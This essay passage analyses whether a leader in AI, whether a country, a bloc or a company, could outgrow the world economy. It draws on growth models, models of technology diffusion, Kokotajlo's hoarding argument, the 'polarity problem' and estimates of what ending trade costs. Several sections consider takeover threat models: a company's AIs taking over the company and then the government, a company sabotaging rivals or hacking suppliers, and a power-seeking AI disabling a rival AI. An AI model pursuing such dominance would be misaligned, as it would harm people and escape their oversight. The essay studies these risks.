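Davidson makes the same point starting from today's growth rate. At 3% a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. His argument therefore requires output to double every couple of years at some stage. He thinks technology might eventually allow output to double within weeks.

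In the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite after 16.7 years. No economy can produce that much, so the model must stop applying earlier, when energy, materials or the time it takes to build a machine start to limit growth. Whether the leader dominates before growth reaches those limits depends on how strongly growth accelerates. In the example, where the equation's exponent is 2, the leader has to grow about 200-fold to reach a 99% share. It would have to grow about 1,600-fold with an exponent of 1.5, and about 300 billion-fold with an exponent of 1.1. If acceleration is weak, growth might therefore reach physical limits while the follower is still a serious rival.

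*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post by a grantmaker at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, shows how a gap can widen even if a country's size has no effect on its growth. In the post's model, poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones but ten years later, because their workers are cheap and machines cost them more. Full automation brings growth of 18% a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay leaves a country with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. A close rival two years behind would lose only about 28% of its income. Once both countries grow at 18%, the gap stops widening.

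### Why the threshold is half of world output

A country that trades extensively gets many of its machines and ideas from its partners, so its growth depends on the size of the whole group. Suppose a country with 25 units faces a trading bloc with 75, and k is again 0.001. After ten years the country has 33 units and the bloc has 300, which leaves the country with 10% of world output. After 13 years its share is about 1%.

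The outcome depends on whether the followers trade with one another. If the other 75 units belonged to ten equal countries that did not trade with one another, the country with 25 would grow faster than any of them and have about 90% of world output after 39 years. When all the followers trade, only a country or bloc with more than half of world output is larger than the rest combined.

The threshold also assumes that everyone gets the growth-accelerating technology at the same time and uses it equally well. In the equation, each side's initial growth rate is k times its size, so a country with a quarter of world output could still win if its k were more than three times as high as everyone else's. A technological lead can therefore make up for a smaller economy while it lasts. Diffusion narrows the differences in k, and Davidson considers it the strongest objection to his argument.

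Forethought's essay calls it quite plausible that the United States would pass the threshold if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3, and an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total. China's ratio is 1 to 4, so the same rise would give it two thirds. Britain's growth shows that a technological leader's share can rise a great deal, but Britain started from only about 1% and was still far below half in 1900. A country that starts at 25% needs a smaller multiple to pass the threshold but has to outgrow a much larger part of the world economy.

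The United States might try to reach half of world output by trading on favourable terms with one country after another, but Davidson doubts that this would work. If the other countries already trade among themselves, the United States would shrink relative to them by refusing to trade, so it would gain little leverage by threatening to do so. An obvious compromise would be to divide the gains so that each country's share of world output stays the same. The United States has also not gained a majority of world output through trade over the past century.

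A bloc could start above the threshold, but only slightly. Davidson's approximate shares of world output are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if any one member left. With a lead that small, the bloc would also take longer to dominate. If everything else in the model stayed the same, it would have to grow almost 5,000-fold before it produced 99% of world output.

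Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Haircuts and legal advice count towards output, but they do not help machines build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats physical expansion separately for this reason and notes that such expansion is easier to measure than the value of new AI products. China manufactures much more than the United States, although its economy is smaller at market prices, so it may be closer to the threshold than its share of output suggests.

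### The cost of going it alone

Growth needs many different products, and no country makes them all. Models that treat output as a single quantity leave this out. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade suddenly would be very expensive. But he replies that if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could go on to outgrow the others.

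The leader recovers from a split much faster if the split comes later. If the leader with 60 units stops trading at the start and its output falls to 20, its growth rate drops to 2%, and it needs 33 years to get back to 60. Suppose instead that it trades with the follower for nine years, and the two grow as a single economy to 600 and 400 units. If they then stop trading and each one's output falls to a third, the leader has 200 units, its growth rate is 20%, and it needs a little over three years to get back to 600. This supports Davidson's claim that a country might accept the loss once growth is very fast. But the leader also gives up the even faster growth that continued trade would have brought.

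The reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 600 units to 200, and the follower's fell by only half, from 400 to 200, the lead would be gone. A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers for essential products could easily lose more than its rivals.

Forethought's essay also describes ways the leader could avoid a sudden loss. It could decouple gradually, so that its economy keeps growing, though more slowly than with trade. Or it could use the threat of a split to negotiate terms that spare both sides the loss and still let it pull ahead. The other countries would accept such terms only if they preferred a slow decline in their share to an immediate break, and they might refuse if they expected the leader to dominate them later.

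### The precedent problem

If a bloc can outgrow outsiders by excluding them, some of its members could later do the same to the rest. In the example of 100 people with equal shares of output, the exclusions could continue until only two people were left. Foreseeing this, the first 51 might never exclude the other 49.

Davidson has four replies. Two are the shared ideology and binding commitments mentioned earlier. Davidson also argues that some groups will take the risk anyway, just as people stage coups even though coups make it more likely that someone will later overthrow them. Finally, if the leader is a single country, its government can prevent a split.

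He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about government is much stronger, because states already prevent secession by law and by force. Ideology has often failed to hold blocs together, as when China and the Soviet Union became enemies while both were communist.

The problem applies to the United States and its allies because, by Davidson's figures, the United States produces almost exactly half of the bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need only one small partner to exclude the remaining members. Its allies would want protection against this before they helped, and they might get it by keeping control of essential technologies such as the machines that make advanced chips.

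### A single company

In Forethought's essay, a company might gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI by automating AI research before its rivals. It might then keep that monopoly by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. The company would control nearly all of the world's mental work, but it would still need factories and robots to produce most goods.

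World output is about $100 trillion a year, and the world has about four dollars of physical capital for each dollar of yearly output, so the company's rivals would hold about $400 trillion of capital. A company that spent $1 trillion a year could buy only a tiny fraction of this. To own more than its rivals, it would have to build machines that copy themselves. If it acquired $1 trillion of such machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than everyone else's capital combined.

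Davidson called the assumptions generous and thought machines probably wouldn't copy themselves so fast immediately after AGI. He estimated that physical capital would double in about a year at that stage. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Rivals would probably have equally good AI long before then.

He now thinks the scenario should start after a software intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The company's AI would then be far more capable than the first AGI and better at designing machines that copy themselves quickly, so he considers the scenario more plausible than he first did. It still depends on the company staying ahead after the burst ends. If rivals got equally good AI while they still owned most of the world's machines, they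 would produce more, learn more from production, and probably keep their lead in capital.

Monthly doubling would also require supplies of ore, energy, land and parts to double every month. A supplier with no close competitor, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the profits or wait for the second-best AI company to make an offer. Governments would have strong security reasons to step in, because a company with that much industry could also produce weapons.

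### The limit on technology and the race for space

Physics probably limits how far technology can improve. A leader near that limit can no longer pull ahead by inventing more, and its followers can catch up. Once they do, countries with equal land, energy and materials would produce about the same amount. So a country that reached 90% of world output through better technology alone would eventually lose most of that lead.

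The leader could keep its lead by using it to claim resources before the others catch up. Forethought's essay mentions patents and the high seas, but by far the largest unclaimed resource is in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that used all of the Sun's energy might grow by a factor of a billion, if it had enough raw materials. If the leader took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would still produce nine times as much as all the followers together after they matched its technology.

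If every country took a share of space equal to its share of world output, the leader's existing lead would become permanent but wouldn't grow. A leader with 60% of output could take 99% of space only if the contest were winner-take-all, and Davidson leaves open whether it would be.

A head start matters most if machines in space can copy themselves quickly. Suppose two countries launch equal numbers of these machines six months apart, and the machines multiply until they have used everything within reach. If they double every month, the first country has 64 times as many machines as the second and ends up with about 98% of the resources. If they double every five years, it gets about 52%. Long journeys between planets and asteroids would slow the doubling and keep the division closer to equal. A country that could destroy or turn back its rivals' spacecraft might take nearly everything,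 even if its machines copied themselves slowly.

Rivals would also have a reason to resist. If they expect the country that takes the solar system to dominate them, they can launch their own machines early, demand a share in proportion to their output, or threaten war while they are still strong enough. Davidson suggests that the leader might persuade them to stand aside by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth, but they would have to believe the leader would keep its promise once it had nothing to fear from them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it leaves unclear who owns the materials a machine extracts there, and it has no enforcement body that could stop a determined leader.

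## Models of how fast rivals copy a leader

In Davidson's growth model, a leader can outgrow the rest of the world because its followers have to invent everything for themselves. Real followers also copy the leader, and how much this helps them keep up depends on how quickly they copy compared with how quickly the leader invents. Economists have had a simple model of this relationship since the 1960s.

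### The catch-up model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier than others. They compared T, the best technology known at a given time, with A, the technology people use.

Their first model has a fixed delay, so that today's practice equals the best technology of some years ago. They found this unreasonable, because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when more profitable ones are waiting. In their second model, practice improves faster the further it has fallen behind:

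dA/dt = φ(T − A).

The rate at which the follower closes the gap is φ, which Nelson and Phelps assumed rises with education. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) applies the idea to countries, with T as the leading country's technology.

Suppose the leader's technology grows at a steady rate g. The follower's growth rate is φ(T/A − 1). A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader, while one that is close behind has little to copy and grows more slowly. The gap settles where both grow at g, which gives

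T/A = 1 + g/φ.

The frontier lag, the time the follower takes to reach a level of technology after the leader does, is then ln(1 + g/φ)/g. Three illustrative cases show how the two measures of the gap can diverge.

| Leader's growth rate (g) | Copying rate (φ) | Leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1.2 | About 9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 6 | About 3.6 years |
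| 50% | 250% | 1.2 | About 4 months |

If the leader invents 25 times faster and copying does not speed up, the follower ends up fewer years behind, but the leader's technology becomes six times as good as the follower's, up from 1.2 times. A shorter lag in years therefore does not prove that rivals are catching up. If copying also speeds up 25-fold, the gap in capability does not change.

The gap also takes time to widen. If the leader's growth jumped overnight from 2% to 50% a year and the copying rate stayed at 10%, the leader's technology would be 1.5 times as good as the follower's after six months, 1.9 times after a year and 5 times after five years. A short burst of progress would therefore leave the follower much less far behind than a long one.

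Followers also invent things themselves, so in Benhabib and Spiegel's version, only the difference between the two countries' own rates of invention widens the gap. If the leader's inventions add 50% a year to its technology, the follower's add 30%, and the copying rate is 10%, the leader's technology settles at 3 times the follower's, instead of the 6 times it would reach if the follower only copied.

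The equation lets followers copy faster and faster as they fall behind, which is too favorable to them. Being far behind does not help a country without electricity copy a new chip design. Benhabib and Spiegel therefore test a second version, in which copying can never add more than the copying rate, φ, to the follower's growth rate. If the leader grows at 50% and a follower invents nothing and has a copying rate of 10%, the gap between them widens without limit. At a copying rate of 250%, the follower still keeps up, with the leader's technology 1.25 times as good as its own.

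Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the second version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country's people needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to keep pace with that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is a weak test, because the threshold was estimated from the same growth records it is supposed to predict. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. So nearly every country could copy well enough to keep pace with a leader growing at an ordinary rate, but the data include no leader growing at a rate near 50%. With advanced AI, the threshold might depend more on chips and electricity than on schooling.

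### A leader that hoards its discoveries

Hanson asked what would let one project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answers that a project can pull ahead without innovating that fast. In his model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard each discovery it makes. Every project can use everything that anyone has published, plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most discoveries, even if it makes only a tiny share of them.

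Suppose the open projects together publish 900 discoveries a year, while a secretive project makes 10 a year and publishes none. After five years the open projects can use 4,500 discoveries, and the secretive one can use those plus its own 50. It is in the lead despite having made only about 1% of the discoveries. If projects with more discoveries also make new ones faster, its lead grows further.

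To judge how large a lead would have to be to matter, Kokotajlo borrowed Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. He thought technological leads of that length were fairly common, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of future.

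In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo retracted a central step of this argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. In the example above, the open projects make 900 discoveries a year, so a lead of 50 discoveries amounts to about 20 days. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 50 discoveries amount to a lead of only two days.

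Kokotajlo compares the projects, when each relies only on its own discoveries, to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart, just as the follower in Davidson's equation stays the same number of years behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

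Kokotajlo concluded that it is much harder for any one project to dominate when many projects share in the progress. He still thought a company might dominate if it was doing about 30% of the strategically important research when the speed-up began. His view is close to Yudkowsky's, that a project's prospects depend on how much of its progress it makes itself.

The ability to take over may depend on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time, a possibility Kokotajlo accepted when a reader raised it. The catch-up model can roughly convert one into the other. At 2% growth, a country 30 years ahead has technology about 1.8 times as good as its rivals'. If the leader's technology grows at 50% a year, it has the same advantage when it is 14 months ahead. By the model's formula, its lead settles above that level if the copying rate is below about 61% a year. So if inventing becomes 25 times as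 fast, copying has to become at least six times as fast to keep the leader below Kokotajlo's threshold. That threshold depends on his reading of military history, and one number is a crude measure of military power.

### Lost revenue and coalitions

Hanson argued that a secretive project forgoes the income from sales. Kokotajlo answers that AI companies often go years without a profit, and in 2019 he gave the example of DeepMind, which was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. His answer is weaker in the fast-growing economy he assumes. If the secretive project's budget stays fixed while its competitors' revenue doubles every year, its budget relative to theirs falls to an eighth of what it was after three years. A company could slow this decline by selling access to its AI, but a government could avoid it altogether by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.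 This is one reason a state looks better placed to hoard AI than a company.

Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the speed-up, after large investments or nationalization. The first company might be a year ahead of the second, and leaks, spying and sales might cut this lead to six months. He equated six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of that period, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so much of the range falls short of the 30 years he considered sufficient.

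The other projects could also unite, share their discoveries and keep them from the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that they could do this easily, because he thought AI progress came mostly from a few gifted people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade in goods. The huge sums developers now spend on data centres weaken his argument, because they suggest that progress also depends on chips, which governments can pool or deny to a rival without getting any researchers to talk.

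He also replied that a successful coalition would be another project, which might itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, the coalition would stop the original leader without keeping power divided. The result would still be multipolar only if the coalition's members kept enough independent power to resist one another.

Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano, whose forecast he had borrowed, as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But Christiano did not think a company could do this. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the United States, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology. He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had taken over the company first.

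### Why companies would build the new machines abroad

Kokotajlo's hoarder can keep its discoveries at home. Davidson thinks a country would find this very expensive. After AGI, the leading country would have an enormous supply of mental work, but that work is worth most when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If the United States had a quarter of the world's physical inputs and kept its AI at home, it would leave the other three quarters to someone else.

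American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad, as in the earlier example of AI systems that instruct workers in German factories. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

Who profits depends on how many AI companies there are. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade. If several companies competed, the German owners of the factories might keep most of the gains. The German government could tax the production in either case.

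The US government could ban the sales, but Chinese competitors might then take the customers. A ban would make the United States poorer but raise its share of future world output, because it would slow everyone else down even more. According to Forethought's essay, the United States probably isn't coordinated enough to impose a ban, and Americans probably wouldn't want to impoverish themselves and other democracies in order to dominate them. The essay argues that a country might still do it if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government and economy, or if the United States and its allies acted together against authoritarian rivals.

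The argument is more convincing about where the machines would be than about who would control them. American companies might use their profits to buy factories abroad, or instruct their AIs not to help customers copy anything. Davidson raises both possibilities but doesn't resolve either.

### Whether leaks dry up

A leader's technology can reach its rivals through several channels, and most of them do not depend on spies.

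| Channel | How it works | What changes if AIs replace the leader's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A company announces a result and shows roughly how it got it | Nothing, unless the company stops announcing results |
| Physical products | Buyers take apart a chip, phone or robot | Nothing, as long as the company sells them |
| Access to a model | Customers train their own AI on its outputs | Nothing, as long as the company sells access |
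| Production abroad | Foreign firms and workers learn by making the product | Nothing, as long as production stays abroad |
| Staff | Employees join a rival or talk about their work | The channel nearly closes |
| Spying | An agent works inside the company or recruits someone there | Human spies lose their way in |
| Hacking | Intruders steal code or a model's parameters | Theft gets harder if the leader's AI is better at security |

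A company can reveal more than it intends when it publishes results. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model to use test-time scaling, it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks even this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

In a comment on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo expected leaks to fall sharply once AIs replaced human researchers. Today, secrets can easily leak through people. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspected that they account for a small minority of diffusion and that selling and publishing matter more. Kokotajlo agreed that the leader's companies would make and sell their products abroad.

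They disagreed more about speed. Kokotajlo imagined China progressing at 100 times the normal pace while American engineers still needed about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product, work out how it was built and set up production. By then the product would be obsolete, so the copying "might as well not be happening". Davidson saw no reason why inventing should speed up more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues, such as the product itself, and would also have very capable AI to help.

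Kokotajlo then realized that Davidson had been imagining both sides with similar AI, while Kokotajlo himself had imagined one side with superintelligence and the other with only human engineers. He accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workforces, diffusion might also speed up almost 100-fold. To see how much this matters in the catch-up model, suppose the leader's growth rises 100-fold, from 2% to 200% a year, and the copying rate starts at 10%.

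| How much copying speeds up | Leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21 | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 3 | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 1.2 | 33 days |

In the most likely case, followers have AI that is good but not the best. Davidson asked why Europe could not copy American products using Chinese AI that was six months behind. Kokotajlo answered from *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. When the leader in that scenario is making algorithmic progress at 100 times the normal rate, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He agreed that Germany might then copy too slowly to catch up. Kokotajlo calls the scenario behind these figures an "extremely unconfident best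 guess", so they illustrate what a very fast takeoff would imply but are not evidence that one will happen.

Davidson's better reply is that the period of extreme advantage might be short. Once the burst of software progress ended, Germany would have access to AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots kept growing in number for years afterward, Germany could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial growth to overlap, so that a leader six months ahead would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI was good enough. Davidson noted that this would require physical capital to double in less than three months soon after the burst, and he thought it was hard to know whether it could.

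Germany might also copy American technology with American AI. If two American projects were about equally advanced, or several companies sold access to the same model, competition would make it hard for them to refuse German customers. A single American project that developed all the new technology itself would have a strong reason to refuse. But if it sold its AI to other American firms, and they owned the resulting inventions, it would lose little by selling to their German competitors too. Davidson concluded that a single company might outgrow the world, but the United States as a whole would do so only if its government restricted trade to keep foreigners out. Other American firms have no special claim on the leading company's AI, and most of them have less to offer that company than ASML and TSMC do.

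A lead in ideas may not last long against a rival with far more computing power. Kokotajlo tried to extend his argument to a small country by supposing that Israel was six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped that example almost immediately because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. In his revised version, Israel keeps its lead only because he assumes that the United States needs another six months to reach superintelligence.

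He was less worried about suppliers. He thought that if ASML refused to cooperate, a company with the only superintelligence could hack it, buy it, bribe its employees or pay its suppliers to sell elsewhere. Both men considered ASML among the hardest cases for the leader.

### The polarity problem

A leader could also stop its followers from catching up by attacking them. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when the first power-seeking AI could permanently disable the second before the second was ready to defend itself. Their simplest model assumes that both AIs take equally long to develop from their first appearance to the point where they can act. The first then needs some time to prepare an attack, and the second needs some time to prepare a defence. The second also starts later, by the length of the lag between them. One AI ends up in control if

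attack time < lag + defence time.

If the lag is longer than the time needed to prepare an attack, the attack will be ready before the defence, however quickly the defence can be prepared. For example, if the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 days to prepare and the defence takes 3, the attack is ready 57 days before the defence. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, with the defence still taking 3, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack.

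The condition does not depend directly on the length of the takeoff, because a longer takeoff delays both AIs equally. Bostrom, by contrast, compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. Takeoff length still matters indirectly, because a longer takeoff gives followers more time to copy the leader, which can shorten the lag.

Fast copying can prevent a leader from outgrowing its rivals without protecting them from a sudden attack. With 100-fold faster copying in the table above, the follower is only 33 days behind and has technology nearly as good as the leader's. Yet under the condition just described, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare would still succeed.

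Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that the lag will often exceed the attack time, and that attack may be quicker to prepare than defence. In cyberwarfare, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it unless the defender has already found it. With much more investment, the advantage may shift to the defender, who can eventually find and fix nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give one set of probabilities for someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days. Under these, a single AI has at least a 92% chance of prevailing, a figure that follows almost entirely from the expected lag.

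An AI that could attack might still choose not to. Rivals could punish a failed attack by refusing to trade with the attacker, which would hurt more if each side made things the other needed. An AI unsure whether it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself, since a leader it hadn't detected might strike first. Having more rivals also makes success less likely. If an attacker had an independent 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals, it would disable all five only about a third of the time.

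The model leaves out defences that exist before the second AI does. A nuclear-armed state can threaten retaliation without an advanced AI of its own, and a laboratory can keep its systems off the internet. A few undiscovered software flaws might be enough to attack a single company's AI, but anyone attacking a major state would also have to deal with its nuclear weapons.

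## What it costs a large economy to stop trading

A leader that wants to keep its technology from rivals has to give up at least some trade with them. Hanson expects this to cost too much, and Davidson accepts for the sake of argument that a sudden split might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. Most of the losses that trade economists have estimated for large economies are far smaller.

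### A formula for the loss

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many different trade models lead to the same result. A country that stops trading altogether loses this share of its real income:

1 − λ^(1/θ).

λ is the share of the economy's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If θ is 5, a 1% rise in the relative price of imports cuts spending on them by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

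The formula works by inferring the rise in import prices from the change in what people buy. As imports become dearer, real income W falls and buyers switch to home goods. For a small change,

d ln W = −(1/θ) d ln λ.

Under autarky, λ equals 1. Adding up the small income changes as λ rises to 1 gives a final income of λ^(1/θ) times the original, where λ in the formula is the value before trade stops. When θ is low, buyers switch only after a large price rise, so the same change in λ means a bigger loss.

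In 2000 the United States spent 93% of its money on domestic goods. Ending all foreign trade would have cost it about 1.4% of its income if θ, which measures how strongly trade responds to trade costs, is 5, and about 0.7% if θ is 10. A small open economy that spends 73% of its money on domestic goods would lose about 6% of its income with θ at 5.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, compare estimating the cost of ending trade to valuing a new breakfast cereal. Shoppers lose little when a brand disappears if they spent little on it or if another brand tastes much the same. But they warn that demand for imports may be much less elastic near autarky, when only the imports hardest to replace remain. Economists usually estimate θ from differences in tariffs and freight costs, which rarely come close to ending trade, so applying the formula to autarky means extrapolating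 far beyond the evidence.

### Why more detailed models give larger losses

The average import share doesn't show which goods a country makes badly or not at all. Suppose imports are 7% of total spending and are all in one sector, which accounts for 10% of total spending. Home producers then supply 30% of that sector. If buyers keep spending the same share of their income on each sector, the loss from ending trade is 1 − 0.3^(0.1/5), or 2.4%, compared with 1.4% when imports are spread evenly. If θ in that sector is 1 instead of 5, the loss is 11%. Levchenko and Zhang find that one-sector formulas understate the gains from trade most in countries whose productivity varies widely between sectors.

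Intermediate inputs, the parts and materials that firms buy to make other products, raise the loss further. When imported steel becomes more expensive, so do domestically built machines and the goods they help produce. If inputs account for half of production costs in a one-sector model, the exponent 1/θ doubles, and the American loss rises from 1.4% to 2.9%.

Using data for 2008, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put the American loss from ending trade at 1.8% of GDP in a model with one sector, 4.4% with many sectors and 8.3% when intermediate inputs are added. Even the largest of these losses is small beside the growth that Davidson's argument requires. An economy makes up a one-time loss of 8.3% in about three years if it grows at 3% a year, and in about four months if it grows at 30%.

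### Japan's opening and the American embargo

Japan is one of the few countries that have moved between autarky and open trade quickly enough for economists to measure the effect. From 1639 its rulers admitted only a handful of Dutch and Chinese ships. After an American naval squadron arrived in 1853, Japan agreed to open its ports, which it did in 1859, and Western powers kept its tariffs at 5% or less.

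Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, collected prices in Japan from 1851 to 1853, when the country was still closed, and records of its trade from 1868 to 1875. They scaled the later trade down to allow for economic growth, valued it at the earlier prices, and found that the imports were worth more than the exports. The difference, which is an upper limit on the gain from trade, was 8 or 9% of GDP.

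By this estimate, almost two thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan did not produce. So even in an economy of farmers and weavers, most of the benefit came from a few goods that had no domestic substitutes.

Bernhofen and Brown deliberately chose a period before Japan imported much Western machinery, and they think the gains from new technology and other long-run effects were probably much larger. An earlier estimate of up to 65% included the late 1870s, when the machinery had begun to arrive, but it also relied on a rise in urban wages that later research did not confirm. So the 8 or 9% figure leaves out what may be the main benefit of trade for a follower like nineteenth-century Japan. A technological leader has less to learn from its partners, so the figure may be closer to its full loss.

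In December 1807 Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, partly to make Britain stop seizing them. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) uses monthly prices to estimate the economic loss. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million. At home, the prices of export goods fell by 27% and those of imports rose by about a third. Irwin estimates the loss at about 5% of national output, with a range of 4 to 6%, at a time when exports and shipping earned about 13% of output. The loss was smaller than those earnings because some imports still arrived and because, he argues, American producers began to make goods they had previously bought abroad. Evidence on this new production is thin, so he had to assume how much of the lost imports it replaced.

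Imports were about 12.5% of output in 1807. With θ at 5, the formula gives a cost of 2.6% for complete autarky, about half of Irwin's estimate for an embargo that left some trade in place. One likely reason for the gap is that the embargo lasted just 14 months, which gave producers little time to adjust.

The embargo also failed politically. Britain did not change its policy, New Englanders talked of secession, and in February 1809 the House of Representatives voted 82 to 33 against keeping the ban. The economy survived a 5% loss, but the government could not keep a majority in favor of the embargo. A small group that ruled through obedient AIs, as in one of Davidson's scenarios, would not need a majority to keep an embargo in place.

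### Splitting the world into blocs

A leader would be more likely to cut off its rivals than to cut off everyone. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) models a split between a Western bloc around the United States and an Eastern bloc around China, with the blocs based on votes at the United Nations. In the model, producers learn from the inputs they import, so a country with more productive suppliers becomes more productive itself. Góes and Bekkers set the strength of this effect so that the model roughly reproduces countries' growth from 2004 to 2019.

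Góes and Bekkers then raise the cost of trade between the blocs until that trade falls by 98%. Some regions lose as much as 12%, and the poorer regions lose most because they had the most to learn. When they remove the flow of ideas, the losses are much smaller and vary less between regions. A split confined to electronic equipment causes losses of between 0.4% and 1.9%.

When trade stops, the poorer bloc loses a larger share of its income than the richer one, which helps a rich leader. The model may overestimate this effect because it treats catch-up growth as a result of trade, when that growth might have had other causes, such as better schools.

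Rich countries could lose more from a different kind of separation, in which governments everywhere bring supply chains home. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, modelled this and estimated that world trade would fall by more than 18% and world output by more than 5%. OECD members would lose between 3.2% and 13.1% of GDP. Canada and the United Kingdom would lose more than 10%, while India and China would lose least, according to GTR's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*. China's share of world output would therefore rise. A leading Western country trying to gain on China would do better to keep trading with its allies than to make everything at home.

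Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, has warned that a split into two blocs could reduce world output by nearly 7% in the long run, according to The New Times' *US-China trade tensions to ripple across world, WTO boss warns*. The separation so far has cost much less. SUERF's *Decoupling without de-globalisation* finds that trade has fallen between geopolitical rivals since 2016 but grown elsewhere, with little loss to the world as a whole. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the current cost at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3% of world output.

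### Inputs that nobody else makes

In these models, a good's importance depends largely on how much people spend on it. They therefore understate the importance of an input that accounts for little spending but has no substitute. The clearest case is the machines that make advanced chips. ASML's yearly sales are about 0.03% of world output, but it is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the chips used for AI.

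Each machine produces light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin per second, then directs the light with extremely smooth mirrors. The mirrors and lasers come from Germany, and the light sources come from an ASML subsidiary in California. TSMC uses the machines in Taiwan, along with specialised chemicals from Japan, to make most of the world's leading AI chips. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn the idea into a machine fit for mass production.

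The formula shows why such an input matters. Suppose a sector accounts for 1% of a country's spending and imports supply 90% of it. Losing those imports costs the country 0.5% of its income if θ is 5, 2.3% if θ is 1, and 21% if θ is 0.1, when buyers can hardly replace the imports at all.

A country that lost access to ASML would keep its existing chips, and its factories could keep running their machines for as long as it could repair them. It would struggle to build new factories for the most advanced chips, so the damage would appear first in the growth of its computing power, which matters more to an AI leader than a few percent of present output. The country could fall back on older lithography machines, which can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Chinese manufacturers, barred by export rules from buying ASML's best machines, have made fairly advanced chips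 this way, at higher cost and with more defects.

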